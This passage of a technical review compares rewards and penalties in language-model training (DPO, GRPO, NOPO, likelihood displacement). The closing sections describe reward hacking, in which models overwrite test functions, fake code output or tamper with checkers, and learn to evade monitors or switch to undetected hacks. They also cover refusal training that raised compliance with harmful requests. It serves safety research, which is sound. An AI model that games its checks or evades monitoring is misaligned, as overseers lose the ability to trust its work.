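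Tang and colleagues also tested Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' method with a small reward. It beat DAPO on all three models, averaging 37.4 percent against 36.3, 45.3 against 44.1, and 60.9 against 60.1 over five benchmarks. Penalties alone had damaged two of these models, so a small reward may be enough to prevent the damage. But the reported scores come from each method's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which could hide a later decline.

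Xu, Peng and colleagues needed the opposite balance, with penalties weighted less than rewards. When penalties had full weight, training often collapsed, and correct and incorrect solutions both became less likely. Reducing that weight made training more stable and improved the results. The difference probably arises because their model trained on a fixed set of another model's solutions.

A single ratio also doesn't account for differences between tokens. Tang and colleagues found that entropy fell when they strengthened rewards on likely tokens or penalties on unlikely ones, and rose when they strengthened rewards on unlikely tokens or penalties on likely ones, as the softmax arithmetic predicts. They then built a method that gives extra weight to both kinds of entropy-raising update early in training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 53.2 percent over three mathematics benchmarks. The rewards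 and penalties contributed about equally in this method, since removing the extra weight from either one lowered the average to 50.8 percent. Removing it from both lowered the average to 48.3 percent.

### Which mistakes are worth penalising

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that the choice of mistakes matters too. They trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right, rewarding it for good formatting, convincing reasoning and an incorrect final answer. They then ran DPO on models that had already been through reinforcement learning, using these solutions as the rejected responses and each model's own correct answers as the preferred ones.

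The table compares this with DPO on ordinary wrong answers and on wrong answers from a model trained with a language-model judge. It shows the average score over seven benchmarks. The paper's averages are lower because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight, but the ranking is the same.

| Rejected responses | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
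| Ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Answers from judge-trained model | 44.2 | 36.5 | 25.7 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible mistakes improved all three models, and only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The other mistakes sometimes did much more harm, up to 4.4 points, which is clearer evidence that badly chosen negatives can undo earlier progress. Since DPO also rewards the preferred responses, these results don't show that plausible mistakes would be safe in penalty-only training.

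Wrong answers also differ in how close the model is to solving the problem. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) compares a model's failures on problems it later learned to solve with its failures on problems it didn't. The model was more uncertain at the start of its answers to the problems it later solved. A penalty may be more useful on those problems, because the model still gives other approaches some probability.

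### The case for penalties from validation results

People who favour penalties can reply that training scores understate what penalties teach. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the distilled model's training reward rose more slowly or fell faster under penalties alone than under rewards alone, but the model trained only on penalties did better on validation problems. The researchers conclude that penalties are key to preserving generalisation.

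The sampling temperature, which was 1 in training but 0.6 in testing, may explain part of this. A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens even rarer. If a model gives a bad token a probability of 1 percent and a good one 99 percent, a temperature of 0.6 reduces the bad token's probability to about 0.05 percent. Over 100 such choices, the chance of avoiding every bad token rises from 37 to 95 percent. Penalties leave a model with a larger number of unlikely tokens to avoid, so it gains more from the lower temperature.

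Mu and colleagues provide stronger support for the reply. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on mathematics and tested it on four benchmarks that they regard as outside the training domain, including science questions. Its average score rose from 41.3 percent to 46.1 with penalties alone, 44.9 with both signals and 44.1 with rewards alone. On a sample of the training problems, rewards alone did slightly better than penalties alone. Some of the gains may come from clearer formatting. On GPQA, a four-option science test, every version of the model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests the checker often found no usable answer.

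In another test, the researchers added a long distraction to mathematics prompts, such as repeated claims that the solver must add 1 to the result, and told the model to ignore it. The model scored 45.4 percent after penalty-only training, 42.4 percent after training on both signals, and 39.7 percent after reward-only training. This effect extends beyond solving new problems of a familiar kind, although the task was still mathematics.

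### Why the studies disagree

In the studies that measured entropy, training on rewards alone narrowed the range of a model's answers. The studies reach different conclusions about how much this matters, partly because Xiong and colleagues report average accuracy, which doesn't reflect lost variety, while Zhu and colleagues also report pass@256, which does.

Mu et al. and Tang et al. each trained the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and in both studies training with rewards alone made it worse. Training with penalties alone also made it worse in Tang et al.'s runs. In Mu et al.'s runs, penalties alone left the model's AIME 2024 score almost unchanged (54.9 percent, down from 55.3) and improved its results outside the training domain.

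The training methods differed in ways that could explain this. Mu and colleagues' objective included a term that kept the model close to its starting point, and Tang and colleagues removed that term. Tang and colleagues also made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so most of their penalties applied to answers from an older version of the model. Mu and colleagues tested the checkpoint that did best on validation data. If penalties first helped a model and later damaged it, testing that checkpoint would show only the help.

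Still, training on penalties alone does not always cause a collapse within a few hundred steps. Mu and colleagues trained their smaller model only on penalties for about 1,700 steps, and it averaged 49.0 percent over ten tests, compared with 47.4 percent for a model trained on both signals. A model trained only on penalties for the first two stages and on both signals for the last averaged 49.6 percent.

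That model had already learned from many correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model on which penalties alone worked best in Tang and colleagues' study, had learned from large amounts of mathematical text. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are also positive signals. Penalties worked well on these models partly because the models had already learned good answers from positive examples and could produce them when penalties made bad answers less likely.

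## Where the probability goes in training on preference pairs

The three views disagree first about whether a penalty steers a model towards anything definite. DPO is useful for studying this because researchers can track the preferred and rejected responses in each pair separately. Even the preferred response can lose probability, as in Ren's experiments, and that probability sometimes moves to a response with the opposite meaning.

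### The two parts of the DPO loss

Let Δ⁺ be the log-probability of the preferred response under the current model minus its log-probability under a frozen reference model, which is usually the model as it was before DPO. Let Δ⁻ be the same difference for the rejected response. The DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ is the same function as in NPO and β is a constant, often 0.1. Researchers call Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ the margin. One training step moves the parameters in the direction

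c × (gradient of the preferred response's log-probability − gradient of the rejected response's log-probability), with c = βσ(−β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)).

The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, and the second is a plain penalty on the rejected one. Both have the same weight c, which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that this loss constrains only the margin, not the probability of either response or where any lost probability goes. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −50. If the preferred response falls to −60 and the rejected one to −80, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the preferred response had risen to −30 and the rejected one had stayed at −50.

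Unlike NPO's weight, c doesn't shrink just because the rejected response has become rarer. If both responses become a thousand times rarer together, the penalty keeps its initial strength. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that the penalty stays too strong even after the margin has grown. They added a factor that shrinks the rejected response's contribution as that response becomes less likely. On a standard image-captioning test, their version scored 142.6, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for fine-tuning on good captions alone. Their method also included an extra training stage before DPO, but they attribute most of the gain to the new factor.

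### Why the preferred response can become less likely

Several groups noticed in 2024 that preferred responses lose probability during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" and gave the first full account of it. They define it as occurring when the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

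*MaPPO* (2025) summarises an earlier explanation, that the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO may already have matched the model to the distribution of preferred responses. The average log-probability of those responses is then as high as it can be, so any further change to the model's distribution must lower it. Other explanations were limited model capacity, or the use of many examples or long responses.

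Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require any of these. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
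|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

The last row has the biggest fall, but that fall is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. The harmful falls happened when the two tokens had similar meanings.

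These results differ from the earlier four-token example, where rewarding B and penalising D made B more likely, because that example let each logit move independently. In a real model, a token's logit is the inner product of that token's vector with the hidden state, a vector the model computes from the text so far. When training moves the hidden state, every logit changes at once. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

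Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, one for how negative the token is and one for how plain it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is less negative and plainer. A step of size 1 in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. "No" is now about 125 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen even though the model now answers "Yes" almost half the time.

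Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the logit of the preferred token, "No", so displacement isn't inevitable. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's. The same happens when the model gives more probability to other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

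### Refusal training that made models refuse less

For longer responses, the hidden states also matter. To measure how similar two responses are, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states at every position in each, giving S⁺ for the preferred response and S⁻ for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is S⁺·S⁻ − S⁺·S⁺, and a higher score predicts more displacement.

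The score also depends on the lengths of the responses. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred response of m tokens and a rejected one of n tokens would score m(n − m), which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real hidden states differ, but in Llama-3-8B more than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden states from different responses were positive. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

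To test the score, the researchers trained three models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure proposed in an earlier paper, did not predict displacement.

They then tried to make two chatbots refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled whether each was a refusal. They preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Since the chatbots already refused most requests, over 70 percent of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates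 on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

The simplest explanation is that penalising one refusal made refusals in general less likely, and the probability went to compliance. Training on only the pairs with two refusals did reduce the refusal rate. Training on only the pairs with two compliant answers also reduced it, but those pairs reward a harmful answer, so displacement isn't needed to explain that result. Part of the overall fall in refusals may therefore have come from rewarding harmful answers.

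As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length. Models trained on these pairs refused more often than before. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an extra reward for the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

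DPO also worked on off-policy data, in this case pairs of responses that other models had written and people had labelled. On-policy data usually make penalties safer, but here the models' own responses caused the damage because the two in each pair were so alike. A developer therefore has to check how different the two responses are as well as where they came from.

### Spillover between pairs

Similarity between responses in different pairs also affects their probabilities. In June 2025, Kim, Bai and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared one DPO step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. With a single pair, the preferred response and one with a similar meaning gained probability, the rejected response lost it, and the probability of unrelated responses hardly changed. With the whole dataset, many preferred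 responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues conclude that an update for one pair also affects related responses in other pairs, and that the combined update can counteract the update for an individual pair.

This suggests a weakness in Razin and colleagues' filter, which scores each pair separately and so can't detect pairs that cause displacement only in combination. It doesn't refute their findings, since they followed training for many steps and chose some pairs for their similarity. They had also proved that extra examples can worsen displacement for a pair with quite different responses.

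Kim and colleagues also prove that many different models can minimise the DPO loss. If one model minimises it, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the responses in the data for one prompt by the same factor and distributes the remaining probability among other responses in any way. For example, a preferred response at 2 percent and a rejected one at 1 percent could fall to 0.02 and 0.01 percent, and the loss would be the same whether the rest went to excellent answers or to nonsense. Because the loss does not specify where the probability goes, that depends on which responses the model already found likely and which ones it represents in similar ways.

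*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. In practice, spillover can raise it, but only if the response resembles something in the data.

Measurements of where the probability goes are hard to interpret. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily during training, and inferred that responses outside the data became more likely, including irrelevant ones. But any one text of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability to begin with, so lowering the probability of two such texts frees almost none for other responses. The inference holds only if many similar texts also lost probability.

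Two studies from 2026 suggest that some displacement is less severe than it looks. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, so most of a preferred response may be little affected. *ACPO* (2026) tracked βΔ⁺ and βΔ⁻ while training a model that handles images and text. Under DPO, βΔ⁺ rose and then declined to about +2, while βΔ⁻ fell to −25. At +2, the preferred response was still more likely than in the reference model. Its probability had fallen from its peak but not below its starting value, so this isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The penalty still produced about 25 of the 27 points of margin.

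Displacement is probably most harmful on tasks with few good answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. If training lowers the probability of a polite reply, another polite reply can become more likely in its place, but most alternatives to a correct proof are wrong.

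Removing the penalties would avoid some of these problems, but the results would generally be worse. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, were among the first to observe displacement. Their main finding, however, was that methods that lowered the probability of some responses, or that trained on the model's own samples, generally did better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses. They explain this by how fast each method can move probability between particular responses. Fine-tuning alone spreads probability across all the good examples and lowers bad responses only as a side effect, whereas a penalty lowers them directly.

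### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO can have a similar problem, the lazy likelihood displacement mentioned earlier. To measure it, Deng and colleagues gave three small models mathematics questions, sampled eight answers to each, and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update from the original parameters and measured how much the probability of the correct answers changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers became less likely on a sizeable share of the questions. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the correct answers generally gained much more probability.

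The smallest gains occurred on questions where some wrong answers were nearly right. One question was how many odd prime numbers there are below 30. An incorrect answer lists the primes correctly, then leaves out 29 when counting them and arrives at 8 instead of 9. Penalizing this answer also penalizes the correct list, which the correct answers contain too.

A small gain in the probability of correct answers isn't always a failure, because rewards and penalties should roughly cancel on steps that correct and incorrect answers share. Rewards alone raise the probability of these shared steps, which makes the sampled correct answers more likely without necessarily making the model right more often. This fits Deng and colleagues' test results, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 percent over five benchmarks after full training with rewards alone and 41.1 percent with GRPO.

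The remedy keeps the penalties but weakens them on selected tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, it uses the similarity of hidden states to estimate how much penalising that token would lower the probability of the correct answers, and reduces the penalty where the estimate is high. This raised the average to 41.9 percent. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 33.9 to 36.3 percent, but all of the gain came from five extra problems solved on one competition set, AMC. The totals on the other four benchmarks were almost identical. The method's effect on the probability of correct answers is clearer than its effect on accuracy.

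The problem can be much worse when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, used GRPO to train models to answer questions using a search engine. In one run, correct answers slowly lost probability between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. Their probability then dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60 percent of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, so penalizing those answers repeatedly penalized good searches too. Search results also differ from the text a model normally writes, which made the model less confident in what it wrote next. Adding a term that resisted drops in an answer's probability prevented the collapse.

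In the search experiments, entropy rose steeply and the models began to write random tokens, whereas the squeezing effect would have narrowed their outputs. The probability of good answers can therefore fall while a model's outputs become either narrower or more scattered.

### How endpoint probing separates rewards from penalties

Tracking probabilities shows the combined effect of rewards and penalties, not what each contributed. Wang and colleagues developed a method called endpoint probing to separate them. It has four steps:

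1. Train a model to the end and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Have the final model answer a set of prompts that it didn't train on. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, calculate the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the endpoints more likely.
4. Calculate the direction of the reward part of the update and that of the penalty part, and take the inner product of each with the direction from step 3.

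A positive score means that a small step on that part alone would move the model closer to its own final answers, and a negative score means that the step would move it away. Because gradients add, the two scores sum to the score for the whole update. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the endpoints lie in the direction (2, 1), the reward part of the update is (2, −1) and the penalty part is (−1, 1). The reward part then scores 3, the penalty part −1 and the whole update 2.

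Wang and colleagues reason that if penalties consistently steer a model towards some target, the final answers should reflect that target and the penalty part's score should stay above zero.

Wang and colleagues first tested penalty-only training by using NPO to train two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to unlearn 200 examples from a benchmark of invented facts. The endpoints were the final models' answers to reworded versions of the same questions. The scores were positive at every checkpoint, so the penalties moved the models in a fairly consistent direction even though nothing in the data specified one. However, the larger model's update pointed less and less closely towards the endpoints during training, and they suggest that the target might not persist with longer training.

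### Penalties in DPO shaped other prompts late in training

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs. On new prompts from the same collection, the reward part of DPO drove Pythia towards its final answers, and the penalty part had no clear effect in shaping them.

Early in training, on prompts from a different collection of requests for help, the reward part moved the models towards their final answers and the penalty part moved them away. Later, the two parts swapped roles. For Qwen3-1.7B, the swap came between steps 120 and 150, and it came at the same point when the researchers sampled the final answers at random instead of taking the most likely tokens.

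Penalties or rewards can be useful even when they move the model away from its final answers. Removing the penalties early in training lowered the models' win rates against their fine-tuned starting points, and so did removing the rewards late in training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, in which each keeps the other from pushing the model too far.

They then tried a schedule that moves gradually from rewards to penalties, which improved all three models they tested. Even the schedules they didn't select as best gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 84 to 88 percent, compared with 72 percent for standard DPO. For this model, the selected schedule used no penalties for the first 100 steps, which is close to the earlier test where removing penalties early lowered win rates. The two results are compatible if the early drop in win rate is temporary, since the removal test measured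 win rates only up to step 120. The judge didn't correct for length, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

### Penalties in PPO and GRPO offset the rewards

In PPO, the reward part consistently moved the models towards their final answers, and the penalty part moved them away by slightly more. In GRPO, the two parts also opposed each other in function calling, simulated retail service and mathematics, though the total varied and stayed positive in mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties sustain exploration by keeping the model from settling on the answers that rewards currently favour. This fits the finding that rewards alone make a model's answers less varied.

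The opposite signs are surprising in the retail and mathematics runs, which scored answers as right or wrong. According to the exact calculation, rewards and penalties have the same average direction in that case, so both parts should score positive or both negative. Sampling could explain the mathematics run, which used a low temperature and never sampled the least likely tokens. Rewards on such samples partly train the model to imitate a sharper version of itself, which would bring it closer to its own most likely answers. Penalties do the reverse. But the retail run sampled at a temperature of 1, so it needs another explanation. Chance may have played a part, since the run had only 16 endpoints.

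Two further experiments suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on whether the data are on-policy. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, the two parts swapped roles as they had with a fixed dataset. The other experiment used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and training penalises each token that a teacher model gives a lower probability than the student does. The penalty part moved the student towards its final answers at every checkpoint. The teacher judges every token separately, so these penalties contain much more information than a single mark for a whole answer. Each experiment was a single run, but together they suggest that a penalty's effect depends on what determines the penalty.

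### What the scores can tell us about breadth

The DPO result is evidence against the narrowest version of the first view, in which a penalty changes little beyond the outputs it targets. Late in training, the penalties shaped the model's answers to prompts from another collection. On prompts like the training ones, however, the rewards shaped the answers, as the third view would predict. Anyone who tests a model only on prompts like those it was trained on could therefore underestimate the effect of the penalties.

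But the breadth here is modest, because both collections consist of requests for help. The scores also don't measure whether the final answers were good. They would be just as positive if the penalties were pushing the model to comply with harmful requests, as may have happened in Razin and colleagues' experiment. And the endpoints come from training on both signals, so they don't show where the model would have ended up if trained on the penalties alone.

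Endpoint probing is also a first-order measure, so it treats the effect of an update as linear. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to the square of the step size. For a small step, the score therefore has the right sign unless it is close to zero. In a direct check, the scores almost perfectly matched the effects of actual single steps of plain gradient descent. But the models were trained with AdamW, which rescales the update for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

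This limitation matters most for PPO, where the scores for the whole update were close to zero and slightly negative. Unless a model becomes much less certain overall, its training steps must on balance have raised the probability of the answers it ends up giving. Slightly negative scores at every checkpoint are hard to reconcile with this. The scores must have missed part of what changed the models, either in AdamW's adjustments or in the hundreds of steps between checkpoints. The opposition between rewards and penalties was much larger than these totals, so it is less likely to be an artefact. A more direct test would resume training from the same checkpoint with and without penalties, then compare the two models on tasks unrelated to the training data.

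## What happens when the judge misses bad outputs

Penalties worked well in mathematics partly because a program could recognise every wrong final answer. Most judges are less reliable, so the three views also differ on which signal developers should trust. A model rewarded for every answer the judge accepts will learn some bad ones, but penalties for rejected answers don't directly discourage the bad answers the judge missed.

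Two studies from November 2026 seem to conflict. In one, models trained only on penalties did better than models that also received rewards for accepted answers. In the other, penalties often failed to stop a model from reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

### Random errors and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calculates the effect of a judge's errors when they occur at random. If a judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, wrong answers score ρ⁺ on average and correct ones score 1 − ρ⁻. GRPO subtracts the group average, which leaves only the difference between these two scores, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A judge that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones therefore gives the same signal as a perfect judge, at 70 percent of the strength.

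Real judges tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model can learn to produce whatever they wrongly accept. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on sums with decimals and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped that format and reached about their usual accuracy, but later. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy stalled. After about 50 steps the checker accepted almost everything, so the models had little left to learn from.

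The worst result came from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The same rule with the word "Certainly" only made accuracy stall, because a model can open with that word and still solve the problem. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

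Wrongly accepting an answer is thus more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, and developers don't always check for it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that in some recent training on programming problems, developers still use the share of tests passed as the reward without checking whether the tests are adequate.

### Penalising only what a check can prove wrong

Xu and colleagues designed negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) for judges whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes every available test may still contain a bug. Problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark average 2.6 public tests, compared with 40 in the full set.

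The table shows how reliable each judge was on answers from Qwen3-4B before training, and the model's pass@16 after training with GRPO or NOPO. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Judge | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 64.5 | 87.9 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 20.7 | 91.3 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
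| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 24.0 | 89.2 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 73.0 | 34.8 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same model, asked to find errors | 46.3 | 12.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

The TACO tests caught 88 percent of wrong answers, yet almost two-thirds of the answers they accepted were wrong, because the model rarely solved these problems. The two rates imply that about 62 of every 1,000 answers were correct. The tests would miss about 113 of the 938 wrong answers, so most of the answers that passed would be wrong.

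For each question, the model writes G answers (16 in these experiments), of which c pass. NOPO applies the NPO loss, the penalty that fades as an answer becomes rarer, to the rejected answers only, and minimises

(c/G) × (1/G) × the sum of the NPO losses of the rejected answers.

NOPO is not purely negative, because the factor c/G makes the strength of every penalty depend on the number of accepted answers. If 12 of the 16 answers fail, each penalty has a weight of 0.25. If only 4 fail, each has a weight of 0.75, so the total weight is 3 in both cases. NOPO ignores groups in which every answer fails, because the factor is then zero.

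Apart from the fading, this is the penalty half of GRPO, which subtracts the group average and so gives each rejected answer a score of −c/G. NOPO keeps these negative scores, drops the positive ones, and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to testing the effect of removing the rewards.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's pass@16 was 46.85 percent before training. It rose to 48.93 percent with GRPO, 50.69 with Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps a small reward, and 52.86 with NOPO. The researchers trained and tested on the same problems in this comparison, though training used only the weak judge. They also tested the models trained on CodeContests on three other programming benchmarks, where pass@16 averaged 23.7 percent before training, 23.3 with GRPO and 29.5 with NOPO.

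GRPO did better with a single attempt, raising pass@1 on CodeContests from 25.0 to 37.2 percent, while NOPO raised it to only 26.9. The two were level at four attempts, and NOPO led from eight onwards. With 512 attempts, the NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 problems, compared with 122 for the original model.

Long training could also make entropy rise out of control in the methods that relied mainly on penalties. Xu and colleagues watched for this and tested the last checkpoint saved before it happened.

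### When cheating pays

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the scoring. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to exploit this flaw in all ten runs.

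They then added a monitor to detect hacks. In some runs it was a larger language model that judged each answer, and in others it was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They compared three ways of using it:

- A graded penalty grows with the monitor's suspicion.
- A fixed penalty applies whenever the suspicion crosses a threshold.
- Screening drops flagged answers from training, so they are neither rewarded nor penalised.

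With a fixed penalty of 3 points, most runs still ended in hacking. Weaker penalties did not stop it at all. Stronger penalties suppressed it more but also raised the risk that the model would learn to avoid detection. With the strongest graded penalty, twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with the model solving fewer than half as many problems as before training. At that strength, the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct answer, so the monitor influenced training more than the tests did.

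The rewards explain why the milder penalties failed. Wong and colleagues consider a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time and makes its errors at random. A hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times in ten, so it averages 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags it 10 percent of the time, so it averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, which is more than the hack.

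But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt gets an average reward of only 0.2. Hacking gets a higher average reward on such a problem, even with this monitor. The two rewards are equal when the model's success rate is 20 percent, which was also its average on these problems before training.

The real monitors were less accurate. On answers set aside for testing, the judge caught 67 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of honest answers. At a 35 percent success rate, a hack would average 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45. The probe caught 51 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of honest answers, so a hack would average 1.97 points and an honest attempt 1.26. With either monitor, hacks would have scored at least as well as honest attempts even before the model learned how to avoid detection.

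The difficulty of the problems matters for the same reason. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, which the model could solve 49 percent of the time before training, only six in ten runs without a monitor led to hacking.

### Why perfect screening still failed

Screening seems safer than a penalty because the monitor's output never enters the score. Experiments that used probes for screening found no sign that the model's internal activity had shifted to avoid the probe, though the model still learned to hack in some runs. Screening offered no advantage when the judges were language models.

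Even perfect screening failed in four runs out of ten. Wong and colleagues knew which answers were hacks and removed every one in this experiment, but they counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and did not solve the problem. Correct answers that replaced the test function stayed in training and earned full reward. These answers made replacing the tests more common, and hacking followed.

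A label that covers only an answer's outcome can miss the habit that produced it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reports that a model became more inclined to hack even after training on answers with perfectly labelled outcomes. The model wrote the answers under one prompt and was then trained on them with a different prompt. Half of the accompanying reasoning mentioned a test case, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests.

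Screening worked much better when developers applied it earlier. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a number game in which a model can either find the right sum or tamper with the files that check it. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 percent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero during the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly. The filter kept the model from learning to cheat during fine-tuning, whereas Wong and colleagues' model discovered the hack during reinforcement learning.

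Penalties also worked in this game, where a simple comparison of files catches all tampering. They reduced cheating to below 20 percent, and honest solutions kept increasing. The penalised model also cheated less on two other programming benchmarks, where rates fell from 38 to 15 percent and from 14 to 3 percent. Even the largest penalty removed only three-quarters of the reward for cheating, so detected cheating still scored more than a failed attempt. A penalty can work even if it leaves some reward for cheating, provided the monitor catches every case and honest solutions score higher.

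### A monitor that recognises only one hack

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a version of the same game with Qwen3-8B and a monitor that could detect only one of three kinds of hack. Without the monitor, the model used that hack in most of its answers. A penalty eliminated it, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating, but another kind of hack, which the monitor could not detect, rose from 1.6 percent of answers to about 26 percent.

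The first view predicts this substitution. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect, because no penalty ever applied to the second hack, which still earned full reward.

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, an alternative to penalties and screening. They add two groups of new neurons to the model and leave the original parameters fixed. Answers the monitor flags update only the first group, while all other answers update both. After training, they delete the first group, and with it most of what the model learned from the flagged hacks. The monitor never changes an answer's reward, so the model gets no extra reward for switching to an undetected hack.

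After this deletion, the model almost never hacked. On a version of the game without the flaw, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning. The separation was necessary, because when the researchers ignored the monitor and let every answer update both groups, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of its answers. The method also needs a second training task without known flaws, in this case ordinary programming problems, to make sure the model works well without the deleted neurons.

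### Better monitors

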